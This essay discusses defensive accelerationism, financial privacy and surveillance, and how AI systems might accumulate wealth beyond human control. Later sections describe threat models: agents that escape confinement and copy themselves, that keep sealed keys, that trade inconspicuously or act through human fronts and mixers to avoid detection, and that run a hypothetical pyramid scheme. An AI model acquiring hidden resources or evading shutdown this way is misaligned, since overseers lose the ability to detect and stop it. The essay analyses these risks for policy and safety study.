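# Financial Privacy in d/acc and the Detection of Wealth Held by AI Systems

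## What do d/acc, financial surveillance and AI wealth mean?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the view that people should prioritize and speed up the development of tools that help them protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. These tools include vaccines, air filters and secure software, and d/acc's best-known advocates also include private digital payments.

Financial surveillance, by contrast, means that banks, payment firms and states routinely collect and check data on everybody's payments and property, without suspecting anyone in particular, to find the few people who launder money, evade sanctions or pay for terrorism. People have argued for decades about how much of this is justified, and AI systems complicate the argument. They can now trade, hire and pay, and if one slipped out of human control, its payments might be one of the few traces anyone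 could notice.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin introduced the name d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He created Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger of payments that thousands of computers keep jointly. The essay responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who had called for more enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm and thought that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm. But he argued that some technologies improve the world far more reliably than others, and that the profit motive alone will not lead people to favor them.

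The "d" in d/acc stands for several words, chiefly defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin began with defence, distinguishing inventions that make it easier to attack people, in the broad sense of acting against their interests, from those that make it easier to hold attackers off. He pointed to Switzerland, where mountains helped a country with a weak central government survive among stronger neighbours. "Differential" means speeding up defensive technology relative to offensive technology. He took this idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

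Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, summarises the idea as building technologies that shift the balance towards defence without giving central authorities more power. He argues that all the parts are needed by considering what happens when each is missing. Spreading technology widely while ignoring defence may avoid a dictatorship today, but it leaves a world where attack is easy and someone can hold power permanently by posing as the protector. Pursuing defence while accepting central control leads, at the extreme, to proposals to fit everyone with a tag that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". Slowing technology down gives up its benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead.

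He added that central control comes in degrees. Routine checks on everybody's payments are much less extreme than the compulsory tag, but they rest on a similar bargain, in which people accept being watched by an institution in return for safety. Buterin still distrusts such bargains. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) attacked a plan, defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, under which safety-minded AI companies would race ahead, use their lead to make a very powerful system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. He considered this much the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases one group decides that it is the good side and should have the power first.

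D/acc treats money as part of cyber defence, Buterin's term for protection against attacks where reasonable people can easily agree who the attacker is, such as a thief breaking into a digital wallet. In his 2023 essay, he compared cryptocurrency to cash because it lets people save and pay without relying on a company that might change its rules on a whim. He also feared governments that let a protest go ahead and then use surveillance to quietly pursue the participants. He acknowledged that some technologies serve both attack and defence. Private payment seems to be one of them, because it protects whoever holds the money.

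### Buterin's takeover routes

In 2023 Buterin described AI as a new type of mind that might overtake humans, rather than as one more invention, and he took the possibility of extinction seriously. This was partly because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever its goal, a superintelligent system would probably be more likely to achieve it if it acquired resources and secured its own safety.

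The objection to d/acc he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for a slow build-up of defences. In January 2025 he proposed two ways to buy time, legal liability and a mechanism for pausing industrial AI hardware, but called both stopgaps. For something more stable, he returned to defensive technology, listing ways an AI could take over the world and matching each with a defence.

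| How the AI takes over | Defence | Tools of this kind in Buterin's essay |
|---|---|---|
| It hacks computers | Cyber defence | Formally verified software, sandboxing, secure hardware |
| It creates a super-plague | Bio defence | Air filtering, pocket air testers, open-source vaccines |
| It persuades people to trust it, or to distrust one another | Info defence | Community Notes (crowd-written corrections on social media), prediction markets |

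The list does not include gaining power by accumulating money. He discussed the same three routes again that summer in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027.

People would still have time to step in while an AI system was accumulating money, although it seems fair to read the list as covering only the final attack. All three routes cost money. Buterin noted in 2023 that a customer can send a genetic sequence to a laboratory and receive the product within five days, and somebody has to pay that laboratory. An AI system with its own funds could also rent computers, or pay people who never learn who hired them. Buterin expects a superintelligent system to seek resources, and money buys most resources, so it is odd that none of his three defences involves looking at who is getting rich.

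### How financial surveillance works

The details of financial surveillance differ from country to country, but most governments follow standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. Ordinary use of a small company's bank account, such as a furniture importer's, involves all the main parts of this surveillance.

**Identity checks.** Before opening the account, the bank must establish who its customer is, a process called "know your customer" (KYC). It asks for the company's papers, the director's passport and the name of the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. In many countries, anyone with more than about a quarter of the shares counts as one. Staff or software then check the names against sanctions lists, and the bank records roughly how much money to expect, from which countries and how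 often.

**Suspicious-activity reports.** Once an account is open, the bank screens its payments, which is called transaction monitoring. Software flags payments that differ from the activity the bank expected or that fit patterns launderers often leave, such as a string of deposits just below a reporting limit, or large sums that arrive and leave on the same day. An analyst reviews each alert. If the analyst cannot explain the payments, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to a national agency, which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The report does not accuse the customer of a crime or require proof of one, and the bank must keep it secret from the customer.

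**Sender details.** When the importer pays a supplier abroad, the "travel rule" requires its bank to send the payer's name and account details, and the recipient's name, along with the money. The receiving bank can then check both parties, and investigators can follow a payment across several banks without starting afresh at each one. In 2019 the task force extended the rule to cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap ordinary money for digital coins and hold coins for their customers.

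**Registers of owners.** A company can belong to a second company, which belongs to a third in another country. Such chains can hide the people who ultimately own a company, so many states require companies to file the names of these people, called beneficial owners, in a central register. An investigator who traces a payment to an unfamiliar company can look up its beneficial owners, if the company filed accurate information.

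All of this relies on an intermediary, a firm between payer and payee that knows who its customers are and is legally accountable. It also relies on the assumption that every chain of ownership ends with a human. An AI system has no passport, so it would have to use a person's name or avoid firms that ask for identification.

### Public blockchains and the tools that hide payments

Cryptocurrency makes it possible to avoid such firms. On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can download the full history of payments. The computers that run the network need this history to check that a payer has the money, because there is no bank to do it for them. Each entry gives the amount, the time, and the addresses of the payer and payee, but not their names. An address is a long string of characters derived from a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can spend the money held there.

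Creating an address is quick and free, and one person can have thousands. Information from outside the blockchain links addresses to names. For example, when a customer withdraws coins from an exchange, the exchange knows whose address received them. An analyst who obtains that name can trace the coins onward, and often back through earlier payments. So an ordinary blockchain payment can be less private than a bank transfer, which only the banks and the authorities can see.

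A self-hosted wallet is a cryptocurrency account whose keys the user holds. No firm approves the application, checks the user's identity, blocks payments or files reports, although the companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens can freeze them at a particular address. A program can generate and keep a key as easily as a person can, and the ledger looks the same either way.

A self-hosted wallet removes the intermediary, but its transactions still leave a public trail. To break that trail, users turn to a mixer. Suppose that 100 people each pay one coin into a common pool, and each later withdraws one coin to a new address. All the deposits and withdrawals are public, but an observer who knows nothing else has only a 1 in 100 chance of matching a given withdrawal to its deposit. In practice observers often do better, because they can use clues such as timing. A withdrawal made five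 minutes after a deposit strongly suggests that the same person made both.

Early mixers had an operator, who knew all the matches and could run off with the coins. Newer ones do without an operator by means of a zero-knowledge proof, which is a proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth. Cryptographers require three properties of it:

- an honest person with a true statement can always convince the checker;
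- a cheat with a false one has only a negligible chance of doing so;
- the checker gains no information except that the statement is true.

Buterin uses the example of a modern passport, whose chip holds the owner's details with a digital signature from the state that issued it. Ordinarily, a person who wants to prove citizenship to a website has to give it their name, date of birth and passport number. With a zero-knowledge proof, the person's phone checks the state's signature privately and produces a short piece of data showing that it did so correctly. The website can verify this data and learns that the visitor is a citizen, but not which one. To stop anyone from registering twice, the phone can add a code that it computes from the passport and the website's address. The same passport always gives the same code on that site, and the code can't be traced back to the passport.

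The proof establishes that genuine passport data went into the computation. It does not establish whether the citizen was holding the phone or had sold the data to someone else, a limit that matters for AI systems.

A mixer applies the same method to money. Each depositor attaches a scrambled version of a secret number to the deposit. To withdraw, the depositor proves that they know the secret number for one of the deposits in the pool, without revealing which one. A one-time code prevents them from withdrawing the same deposit twice. Privacy Pools, a more recent protocol, also lets users prove that their money came from a stated set of deposits.

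### AI wealth

AI wealth means money or assets that an AI system controls in practice and that no human effectively directs, regardless of who owns them on paper. The money a software agent spends when its user asks it to book a flight is not AI wealth, because the user directs the spending.

The words "on paper" are there because legal ownership is a poor guide to who controls wealth. The law does not generally recognise software as an owner, so ownership records, if they exist, will name a human being or a company. An AI system might hold the only key to a self-hosted wallet, or use a company whose human director signs whatever arrives by e-mail without asking who sent it. The company would pass an identity check, and the register would list a real person.

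A detector of AI wealth would therefore have to learn where the money came from, who controls it, how much one controller holds in total, and what the controller spends it on. Financial privacy exists to keep much the same facts from governments, companies and thieves. In his 2025 essay, Buterin wanted people to be free from interference by both governments and "superintelligent bots", and he listed "KYC and surveillance" among the harms that badly designed AI liability might cause. The essay does not discuss how these concerns conflict. A dissident receiving donations under a hostile government and an AI system saving up to rent computers would use the same wallets, mixers and proofs, so tools that hide the dissident's payments would also hide the AI system's.

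## Why do d/acc advocates defend financial privacy?

Buterin did not always value privacy highly. *Vitalik Buterin on privacy*, from moera-blog, quotes him recalling his earlier view that "in a well-running society it's probably optimal that everyone sees everything". At that time, he thought ordinary people needed privacy tools mainly to get around silly rules and to stop the government from being the only one that could see everything. He later decided that people would need privacy even in a well-run society. By May 2018, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Buterin Shifts Stance on Privacy*, he was saying that for anything seriously private he would probably turn first to Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide payments.

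His fullest defence of privacy is his April 2025 essay *Why I support privacy*, which covers freedom, social order and progress. Most of it is about information in general rather than money, and some parts support private payments much better than others.

### Freedom, order and progress

Buterin starts with the "transparent society", an idea that was popular around 2000. Scott McNealy, who ran the computer company Sun Microsystems, had told people that privacy was dead and that they should get over it. The writer David Brin had proposed letting citizens and governments watch one another to keep everybody honest. Buterin thinks these optimists wrongly assumed that political leaders would be mostly well-meaning and that people would become so tolerant that being seen would do little harm to anyone.

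He gives a fairly mundane example from his own life. Strangers in Chiang Mai, Thailand, photographed him and put the pictures online, according to a summary of the essay by BlockTempo, a Chinese-language cryptocurrency news site. He had nothing to hide, but other people could now misread what he was doing or use it against him. He argues that without privacy, people must consider how everything they do will look, as well as whether it suits them.

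This part of the argument applies easily to money, because a year of someone's payments can show their religion, illnesses and politics. If a person donates to an unpopular cause on a public blockchain, their employer may see it. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a LessWrong post, gives the counterexample of sexual minorities, who have probably gained acceptance partly because reduced privacy let people discover how many ordinary neighbours were gay. But many of those neighbours chose to come out and decided whom to tell first, which people can't do when their payments are leaked.

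The section on order begins with voting. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a proposal that would cost each of them $5,000. If each vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, as Buterin assumes for simplicity, voting against the proposal is worth only 50 cents to each voter. A company that wants the proposal to pass could offer $1 a vote, buy a majority for $5,001, and leave the voters $50 million worse off. A secret ballot prevents this because the company can't check how people voted.

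Buterin also argues from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can gain by acting together. If three people divide $100 by majority vote, some two of them will always have no more than about $67 between them, and those two can vote to share the whole $100. The person they leave out can then tempt one of them away with a better offer, and so on forever. Game theorists say that a game like this has an empty core, meaning that whatever the division, some group could do better by breaking away. Buterin thinks privacy helps institutions avoid this instability by making many such deals impossible to arrange or enforce. If only a few people can see what everyone is doing, those few will control the deal-making.

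This is a good argument for secret ballots, because they make bribery harder, but a much weaker one for secret payments, which make it easier. Buterin also mentions judges and officials who award contracts. The public has reason to protect their deliberations, but also to want to know who pays them. Payment privacy gives officials some protection, because a blackmailer could use records of a judge's gambling debts, but those records might also show an investigator that somebody had paid the debts off.

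His argument about progress is that people will share useful data if they can do so safely. BlockTempo describes his example of a portable air monitor that publishes readings with a zero-knowledge proof, so everybody can learn about the air without learning where the owner has been. He applies the same reasoning to money, citing Privacy Pools, which let people show that their coins did not come from a known theft. He also accepts some limits on secrecy, and supports banning the non-compete clauses that companies use to stop departing staff from taking their knowledge to a rival. But he rejects hiding records from everyone except the police, mainly because stored records leak and governments change.

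### Distrust of the centre

The argument in the essay on privacy does not depend on d/acc, but d/acc adds a suspicion of whoever is doing the protecting. In *d/acc*, Buterin used examples from Covid to support his remark that the centre is a source of risk. Government-funded research may have started the pandemic, he wrote, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He expects something similar with AI. He thinks militaries are the most likely culprits if a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe, and that governments would exempt their own militaries from any safety rules they passed. If he is right, a state that searched payments for signs of a dangerous AI system would probably not search its own military's accounts, which are the ones he worries about most.

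Buterin's remark about identity checks and surveillance comes from a passage on who should be liable when an AI system causes harm, not from a discussion of payments. He would prefer to put much of the liability on users, because they decide what the system does and the threat of being sued would push them towards tools that respond to their wishes and away from "self-sustaining intelligent life". He also thinks that liability placed close to the final use is less likely to lead companies to keep their software closed, demand identity documents, watch customers, or quietly collude with the state to deny people bank accounts.

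The d/acc response to concerns about AI wealth is to discourage people from building independent AI systems. Buterin acknowledged that this approach may leave nobody to pay for a disaster, because some users are poor and some are anonymous. He answered that most customers of AI companies are neither, and that developers and the firms offering AI as a service could share the liability. He also suggested making the owners of hacked equipment liable, to encourage better security. These proposals help, but private payments would make anonymous users more common, and courts can't reach them.

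### How AI changes the argument

AI makes existing records more revealing because it can draw conclusions that no human would have had time to reach. Suppose someone used one unnamed address in 2019 to pay a clinic and buy a concert ticket, and mentioned the ticket's price online that evening. No investigator would have compared millions of payments with millions of posts on the chance of finding a match, but an AI system could do it for little money and identify who had paid the clinic.

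Developers made much the same point in *Ethereum Privacy*, a discussion that began in 2025 on the forum Ethereum Research. One of them argued that people lose privacy when an observer works out who owns what, and that seeing the data does little harm by itself. Public blockchains show many payments that nobody cares about because nobody can connect them with a person. If this is right, a blockchain can become less private over time even if nobody publishes anything new.

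BlockTempo's summary of Buterin's essay includes two practical worries, that companies will use AI to charge each customer a different price and to predict and steer what people do. Both seem realistic. But the argument is strongest against public ledgers. Banks also hold revealing records, though they restrict access and can eventually delete them. A person could accept everything Buterin says about AI and still conclude that payments should be hidden from the public but visible to a well-regulated bank. Buterin needs his separate argument that central record-keepers are themselves dangerous to rule that out. Better AI analysis of payments would also help anyone looking for wealth held by AI systems, at least while the payments remain visible.

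The other argument about AI is that a hostile AI system can read an open ledger as easily as the police can, so Buterin's worry about interference by AI systems applies to financial records too. Such a system could look for people who hold a lot of money and protect it badly, or find out who pays for its opponents' work.

On an open ledger, people and an AI system could watch each other's money, but the AI system would probably learn more. Most people buy cryptocurrency through an exchange that has their name on file, get paid at regular times and keep using the same few addresses. A program can easily create a new address for every payment. This is an argument for privacy, although mixers and similar tools would help the AI system hide its money even better while giving everyone else some of the same protection.

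Buterin's own software shows how closely these two effects are linked. *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents* (Faridi, 2026) describes an experimental program that Buterin put around his personal AI agent. The agent sometimes has to consult a language model run by an outside company, which could profile him from the questions and payments. The program pays anonymously, hides the network connection and handles prompts on his own device to keep sensitive details from leaking. Buterin directs the agent, so its money is not AI wealth. But a company that cannot tell which customer is paying would also have trouble telling whether a human is behind the payment.

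### From essays to wallets

Organisations connected with Ethereum do most of the practical work on payment privacy, and many of their reasons have nothing to do with d/acc. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), a non-profit that funds much of the network's development, published *The Ethereum Foundation's Commitment to Privacy* that October. It announced a group of 47 researchers, engineers and coordinators, building on a team that had worked on privacy since 2018. The statement mentioned dignity and freedom from coercion, but it also addressed businesses, which are unlikely to use a ledger that lets competitors see what they pay their staff.

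*Privacy is existential* (Van Valkenburgh, 2025) gave another reason, which concerns Ethereum rather than d/acc. Van Valkenburgh, who directs Coin Center, an American group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, argued that Ethereum cannot be truly neutral without privacy at its lowest level. The people who run the network's computers process payments for strangers. If they can see whom they are serving, a government can more easily hold them responsible for not refusing a payment.

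In a talk transcribed as *Getting Serious About Ethereum Privacy*, Buterin distinguished hiding the payer and payee on the ledger from two other problems, the traces people leave when they send a payment and those they leave when they read the ledger. For example, if a wallet requests the balances of five addresses from a company's server, the company can infer that one person probably owns all five. Devcon's *Vitalik Buterin & Roger Dingledine on Integrating Tor into Ethereum* records him announcing, at a 2025 event in Argentina, that the foundation was working to add Tor, a network that hides where an internet connection comes from, across Ethereum.

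The foundation's most concrete project for ordinary users is Kohaku, a model wallet with a toolkit that other wallet makers can copy. By late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Links Default Wallet Privacy to User Security*, Kohaku's developers listed connections to three privacy systems: Privacy Pools, Tornado Cash and Railgun. The foundation wanted wallets to turn privacy on by default, and cited hacks and security flaws from the previous week as a reason. Defaults matter because using a mixer is suspicious if only people with something to hide bother to do it, but not if every wallet does it automatically.

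Buterin has meanwhile given this work a broader purpose. In a March 2026 post, he called for "sanctuary technologies", free and open-source tools that help people live, work, communicate and build wealth while withstanding outside pressure. According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, he also admitted in the post that Ethereum had done very little to improve people's lives during the political troubles of recent years. Ten days after the post, the foundation published a 38-page mandate committing itself to censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security. Buterin was still promoting the idea of sanctuary technologies in May, when *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed it alongside the danger of relying too heavily on automated systems.

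This is close to d/acc, and Community Notes appears as an example of both. Buterin's aim is to prevent any person, organisation or ideology from winning so completely that everyone else has nowhere to go. Blockchain Commons, a group that works on digital identity, welcomed the aim but objected to some of the examples. Starlink, the satellite internet service, is on his list although a single company owns it and could change its mind. A more important difficulty for AI wealth is that a payment network designed to withstand outside pressure would also withstand people's attempts to cut off an AI system.

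Ethereum's technical plans now reflect this commitment. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin puts privacy and quantum resistance front and center* (2026) reported that strong privacy had become a core goal of the roadmap to 2029, though it was absent from the 2023 version. The Ethereum Foundation had cut a fifth of its staff two months earlier and calls the roadmap a draft, so the work may well finish late.

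### The dispute over unconditional privacy

People working on financial privacy disagree about whether users should have to prove anything to get it. The roadmap that opened the *Ethereum Privacy* discussion called for privacy "unconditionally, without forcing users to prove their innocence", and would have made payments private by default.

Ameen Soleimani, who wrote the original Privacy Pools paper with Buterin and others, replied that this would be a bad idea unless users could also dissociate themselves from criminals. He objected to the usual comparison with encryption because a person can encrypt a diary alone, but anonymous payments require other users to hide among. Each user's transactions help hide everyone else's. If some users are North Korean hackers, honest users help hide stolen money whether they want to or not, and exchanges may refuse their coins. Soleimani therefore thought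 that letting people choose which users they associate with would increase their freedom.

Soleimani also asked his readers to imagine being a regulator trying to separate legitimate money from criminal money. Fabian Schär and Matthias Nadler, who later became his co-authors, had suggested requiring users to show their full transaction history to a financial authority. Soleimani disliked this because it would create a record of everyone's payments that someone could steal or abuse. With Privacy Pools, users could instead prove publicly that their money did not come from known criminal deposits.

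Not everyone was persuaded. One participant thought that privacy by default, like that of cash, had proved itself over a long history, and that Soleimani was giving outside authorities a role they no longer deserved. Another worried about losing Europe, where new rules threatened anonymous cryptocurrencies. In a separate discussion, *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy (90 % slash)*, a more radical dissenter argued that Ethereum did not need extra privacy in its base layer, and warned that developers could be prosecuted for helping drug dealers and tax evaders.

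Soleimani seems right that anonymity, unlike encryption, depends on other people. His word "allow" implies that users can choose whether to provide a proof. But if every large exchange requires one, a user who declines has money that is hard to spend, so the choice is voluntary only in the software. Whoever decides which deposits count as criminal also gains some of the central power that d/acc is supposed to avoid.

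Buterin responded to the roadmap with a simpler one, which he said was not meant to compete with it. BlockTempo summarised his plan as building Railgun and Privacy Pools into wallets and turning them on by default. That puts him somewhere between the two camps. D/acc's principles do not settle the dispute, since they favour protection from both thieves and authorities. The two camps were arguing about stolen money, and an AI system that had earned its money honestly would have no need to dissociate itself from a theft.

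### Is private money historically normal?

Buterin argues that for most of history, almost every conversation was private and left no record. He thinks officials have this history backwards when they complain, as they often do, that encryption is making criminals invisible. Supporters of private payments make a similar argument about cash, which people have used for centuries without telling anyone what they bought.

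Critics can accept this for small payments made in person but still reject it for large sums sent over long distances. A million dollars in $100 notes weighs about ten kilograms, and somebody has to carry it. Before electronic payments, a person who wanted to move a fortune abroad without carrying it usually needed a merchant, banker or informal money broker who knew at least some of the people involved. Private cryptocurrency is new in letting people send such sums in minutes, without carrying anything or using an intermediary who knows any of them.

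The defenders reasonably answer that routine surveillance is also new. Bankers in the past may have known their clients' business, but they kept it in their own ledgers, and the United States passed its main law requiring banks to keep records for investigators and report large cash transactions only in 1970. History therefore offers no example of a fully private or a fully watched financial system. It supports Buterin fairly well on everyday spending and the critics on large transfers, which are more relevant to AI wealth. Moving a fortune privately used to mean moving cash, and an AI system would have needed a person to carry it.

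## How could an AI system come to hold wealth that no human controls?

A blockchain payment doesn't need a courier or a banker, so an AI system with a wallet could receive, keep and spend money without anyone's help. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that this makes AI agents dangerous in ways that a bank card would not. Payment companies already let agents buy things through ordinary accounts, but a bank can watch those payments, refuse them and often reverse them.

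### From four properties to three harms

The argument starts with four properties of blockchains. Marino and Juels use "sovereignty" to mean that no bank or government can stop a payment or freeze an account. "Immutability" means that nobody can reverse a payment once the network has accepted it. "Pseudonymity" means that people use addresses instead of names. The fourth property, trustless transactions, depends on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. For example, a buyer can put the price of some goods into a smart contract that pays the seller on delivery, so two strangers can trade without trusting each other or relying on a court.

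To show what these properties could lead to, Marino and Juels imagine an agent that has some cryptocurrency and instructions to increase it. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, though its owner hadn't asked for fraud or ruled it out.

Sovereignty and immutability produce a harm called autonomy, meaning that people cannot stop what an agent does. If an agent put a pyramid scheme on a blockchain, nobody could delete it, so it could keep taking victims' money even after somebody switched the agent off. Harmless activity would be just as hard to stop. An agent might trade ordinary coins to pay for computers that it would later use in an attack, and nobody could block the trades, even if somebody had thought to object.

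Pseudonymity leads to a harm that Marino and Juels call anonymity. Investigators may be unable to trace a scheme to the AI agent that wrote it, and researchers can't count the schemes that AI systems run, because an agent's payments look like a person's. Marino and Juels also apply this to lawful trading. If an undetected rogue AI system is trading coins to build up funds, they write, this "may not be conspicuous among other blockchain activity", and people may find out too late.

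Trustless transactions lead to what has been called automaticity. A smart contract guarantees payment, so it could attract helpers who would never trust an unknown employer. Some would be criminals, and others would be ordinary suppliers, such as sellers of computing power, who did not know their customer was an AI system.

The claim about inconspicuous trading matters most for AI wealth. It is plausible, but Marino and Juels did not test whether analysts can tell AI trading from human trading, and AI systems may trade in recognisable ways. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of trading accounts that all ran on the same language model. On one day in March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Human crowds sometimes do this too, and these accounts shared their software as well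 as their model. This pattern would not reveal a lone agent running different software.

Marino and Juels concede to their critics that exchanges and the public ledger can reveal people's identities, that networks have occasionally reversed payments, and that some smart contracts let people intervene. They also concede that AI systems may turn out to be safer than pessimists expect.

Undoing payments is a last resort. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about AI agents whose owners have died, notes that halting a single contract in 2016 took a contested change to the whole Ethereum network. Freezing money is more practical. According to Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, agents mostly pay in dollar-backed tokens because they need predictable prices. Marino and Juels list the issuers' power to freeze these tokens as a possible safeguard. So an AI system's money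 might be much less sovereign than their general account of blockchains suggests, if somebody could tell the issuer which address to freeze.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

Juels also co-edited a survey of the field, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), so it is not an independent check on his argument. The survey uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI systems that nobody can shut down. Somebody might release an agent designed to keep itself running, or an agent built for an ordinary service might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. Such an agent might have a cryptocurrency wallet, social media accounts and other tools.

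This was still a future risk when the survey appeared in August 2026. The survey reported that existing models could copy themselves on one machine but could not yet spread to outside computers unaided, with identity checks a particular obstacle. It left open which technical and institutional mechanisms could reliably detect unstoppable agents and shut them down when no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. Detection and shutdown need separate answers, because an analyst might correctly identify an AI system's wallet and still have nobody to contact who could shut the system down.

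The law has a similar gap. American money transmission rules apply mainly to firms that exchange or administer virtual currency, and much less to people who only use it. An agent that pays other agents directly from its own wallet may never deal with such a firm. Investigators would normally look for the service's operator, but Allen and colleagues find it unclear whom investigators could reach if no human directs the payments.

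Wealth is neither necessary nor sufficient to make an agent hard to stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs but runs on a single rented computer. Shutting down that computer disables the agent however much money it has. To survive, it would have to spend some of the money on other computers and start copies there faster than people could shut the copies down. Savings could pay for this copying, which is the main reason to worry about an AI system's savings before it has done anything harmful with them.

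### Whose name would be on the money?

An AI system could hold its own keys, act through a person or company, or openly run a business whose owners have stopped directing it. An investigator would find different evidence in each case.

An AI system could hold wealth that no human controls if it alone held the keys that sign its payments. A developer can run an agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* explains that the agent can generate its keys there, and then nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract them or sign a payment in its place. The evidence would be a public trail of payments with no name attached. Most agents that make payments today are much more restricted. Wu notes that people usually give them spending limits and a list of approved actions.

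The paper's subject suggests that AI wealth could arise in a fairly ordinary way, when someone sets up such an agent to earn money and then dies. If the agent keeps earning, its savings become AI wealth, even though it never escaped and its owner meant no harm. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a paper on the same theme, cites Spore.fun, a live experiment with agents that held their own wallets and paid for their own computing. Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke tokens.

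Most developers would presumably want some of the money their agents earn. Qu and colleagues describe agents that keep everything they earn, agents that share a wallet with their developer, and agents that pay their developer part of any surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first. If so, many early self-funding agents would leave a trail of payments to a person. That person might profit from the agent without directing it, but investigators would have someone to question.

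An AI system could hold wealth through a human or company front, which would leave far more paperwork than acting without one. The front would have a bank account, contracts, tax returns and perhaps an entry in a company register. These records would be accurate, except that they would imply that the named person makes the decisions. That person might know the truth or believe they work for a busy employer abroad. Qu and colleagues point out that at least one platform already lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks.

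Unless the law allowed companies without human members, an AI system using a company to hold wealth would need a person to be listed as a member. Investigators could interview that person or read the instructions they received. Those instructions would be much better evidence than the company's payments, which would look like those of any small company.

**An openly AI-run business.** Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system plotting to take it. As AI systems get better at choosing investments and suppliers, companies that insist on close human oversight will fall behind those that hand the decisions over. Eventually AI systems may do so much work, so fast, that oversight achieves little even in companies that keep it.

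Kulveit and colleagues think markets serve people fairly well today partly because people do most of the earning and spending. Pay for work accounts for about 60% of American national output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. If AI systems replaced most workers, households would receive less money and AI systems would make more spending decisions. They add that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". They are forecasting from incentives, and competition might work differently if customers or insurers insisted on human managers.

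A company like this could publish its accounts, pay its taxes and list every shareholder, and its records would still not show whether the shareholders decided anything. Shareholders in ordinary companies seldom make decisions either, but they leave them to human managers. If an AI system replaced those managers, it would be hard to say exactly when the company's money became AI wealth. A reasonable test is whether the owners could still overrule the system in practice. Their right to overrule it gives them little control if using it would bankrupt the company.

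Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a small example of a business openly managed by an AI. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna acts as chief executive and chooses the products and prices. The founders of Andon Labs, which studies how AI systems behave in real work, signed the lease and gave Luna its instructions. After that they could simply observe, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Luna's replies in an interview with Sherwood News included "I own and operate Andon Market." This is not evidence of ownership, since a language model can produce such a sentence whatever the terms of the lease. The founders can presumably end the experiment when they like, so the shop's money is not AI wealth.

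### What have AI systems earned?

An AI system can only accumulate money if it earns more than it costs to run. Qu and colleagues give the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The costs, in order, are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts.

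Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and another system that cost about $1 an hour to run. An agent with those earnings and running costs would pay $168 for a week of continuous work and keep $32. At that rate it would take about six years to save $10,000. But they note that an agent need not be good at everything or make money all the time. It could survive on one profitable kind of work and stop when there was none.

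The best-known AI fortune, Truth Terminal's, came from publicity. Truth Terminal is a language model that the researcher Andy Ayrey trained on his conversations with another model and allowed to post on X. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that Marc Andreessen gave it about $50,000 in Bitcoin. It then became known for promoting an absurd religion. In October 2024, somebody created a joke token called GOAT in the religion's honour, and an X user asked for Truth Terminal's wallet address so that people could send it some. It received about 1.93 million tokens, which were worth a million dollars once the price reached 52 cents.

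Truth Terminal is Marino and Juels's most famous example of an AI agent with cryptocurrency, but people did much of the work. Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the model answered. In Agnew's interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described picking among the model's possible outputs and following the most novel ones. He also controlled the wallet's private keys, according to the cryptocurrency research firm Four Pillars, so Truth Terminal could not transfer anything itself. Lazar mentions that people tried to trick the model into sending them money, which was pointless because it could act only through Ayrey.

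Truth Terminal's money was therefore not AI wealth. But the episode shows that people will give an AI system a fortune because they find it entertaining. They also cared that it was an AI, since the token's price plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. An AI system that wanted to stay hidden probably couldn't earn money this way.

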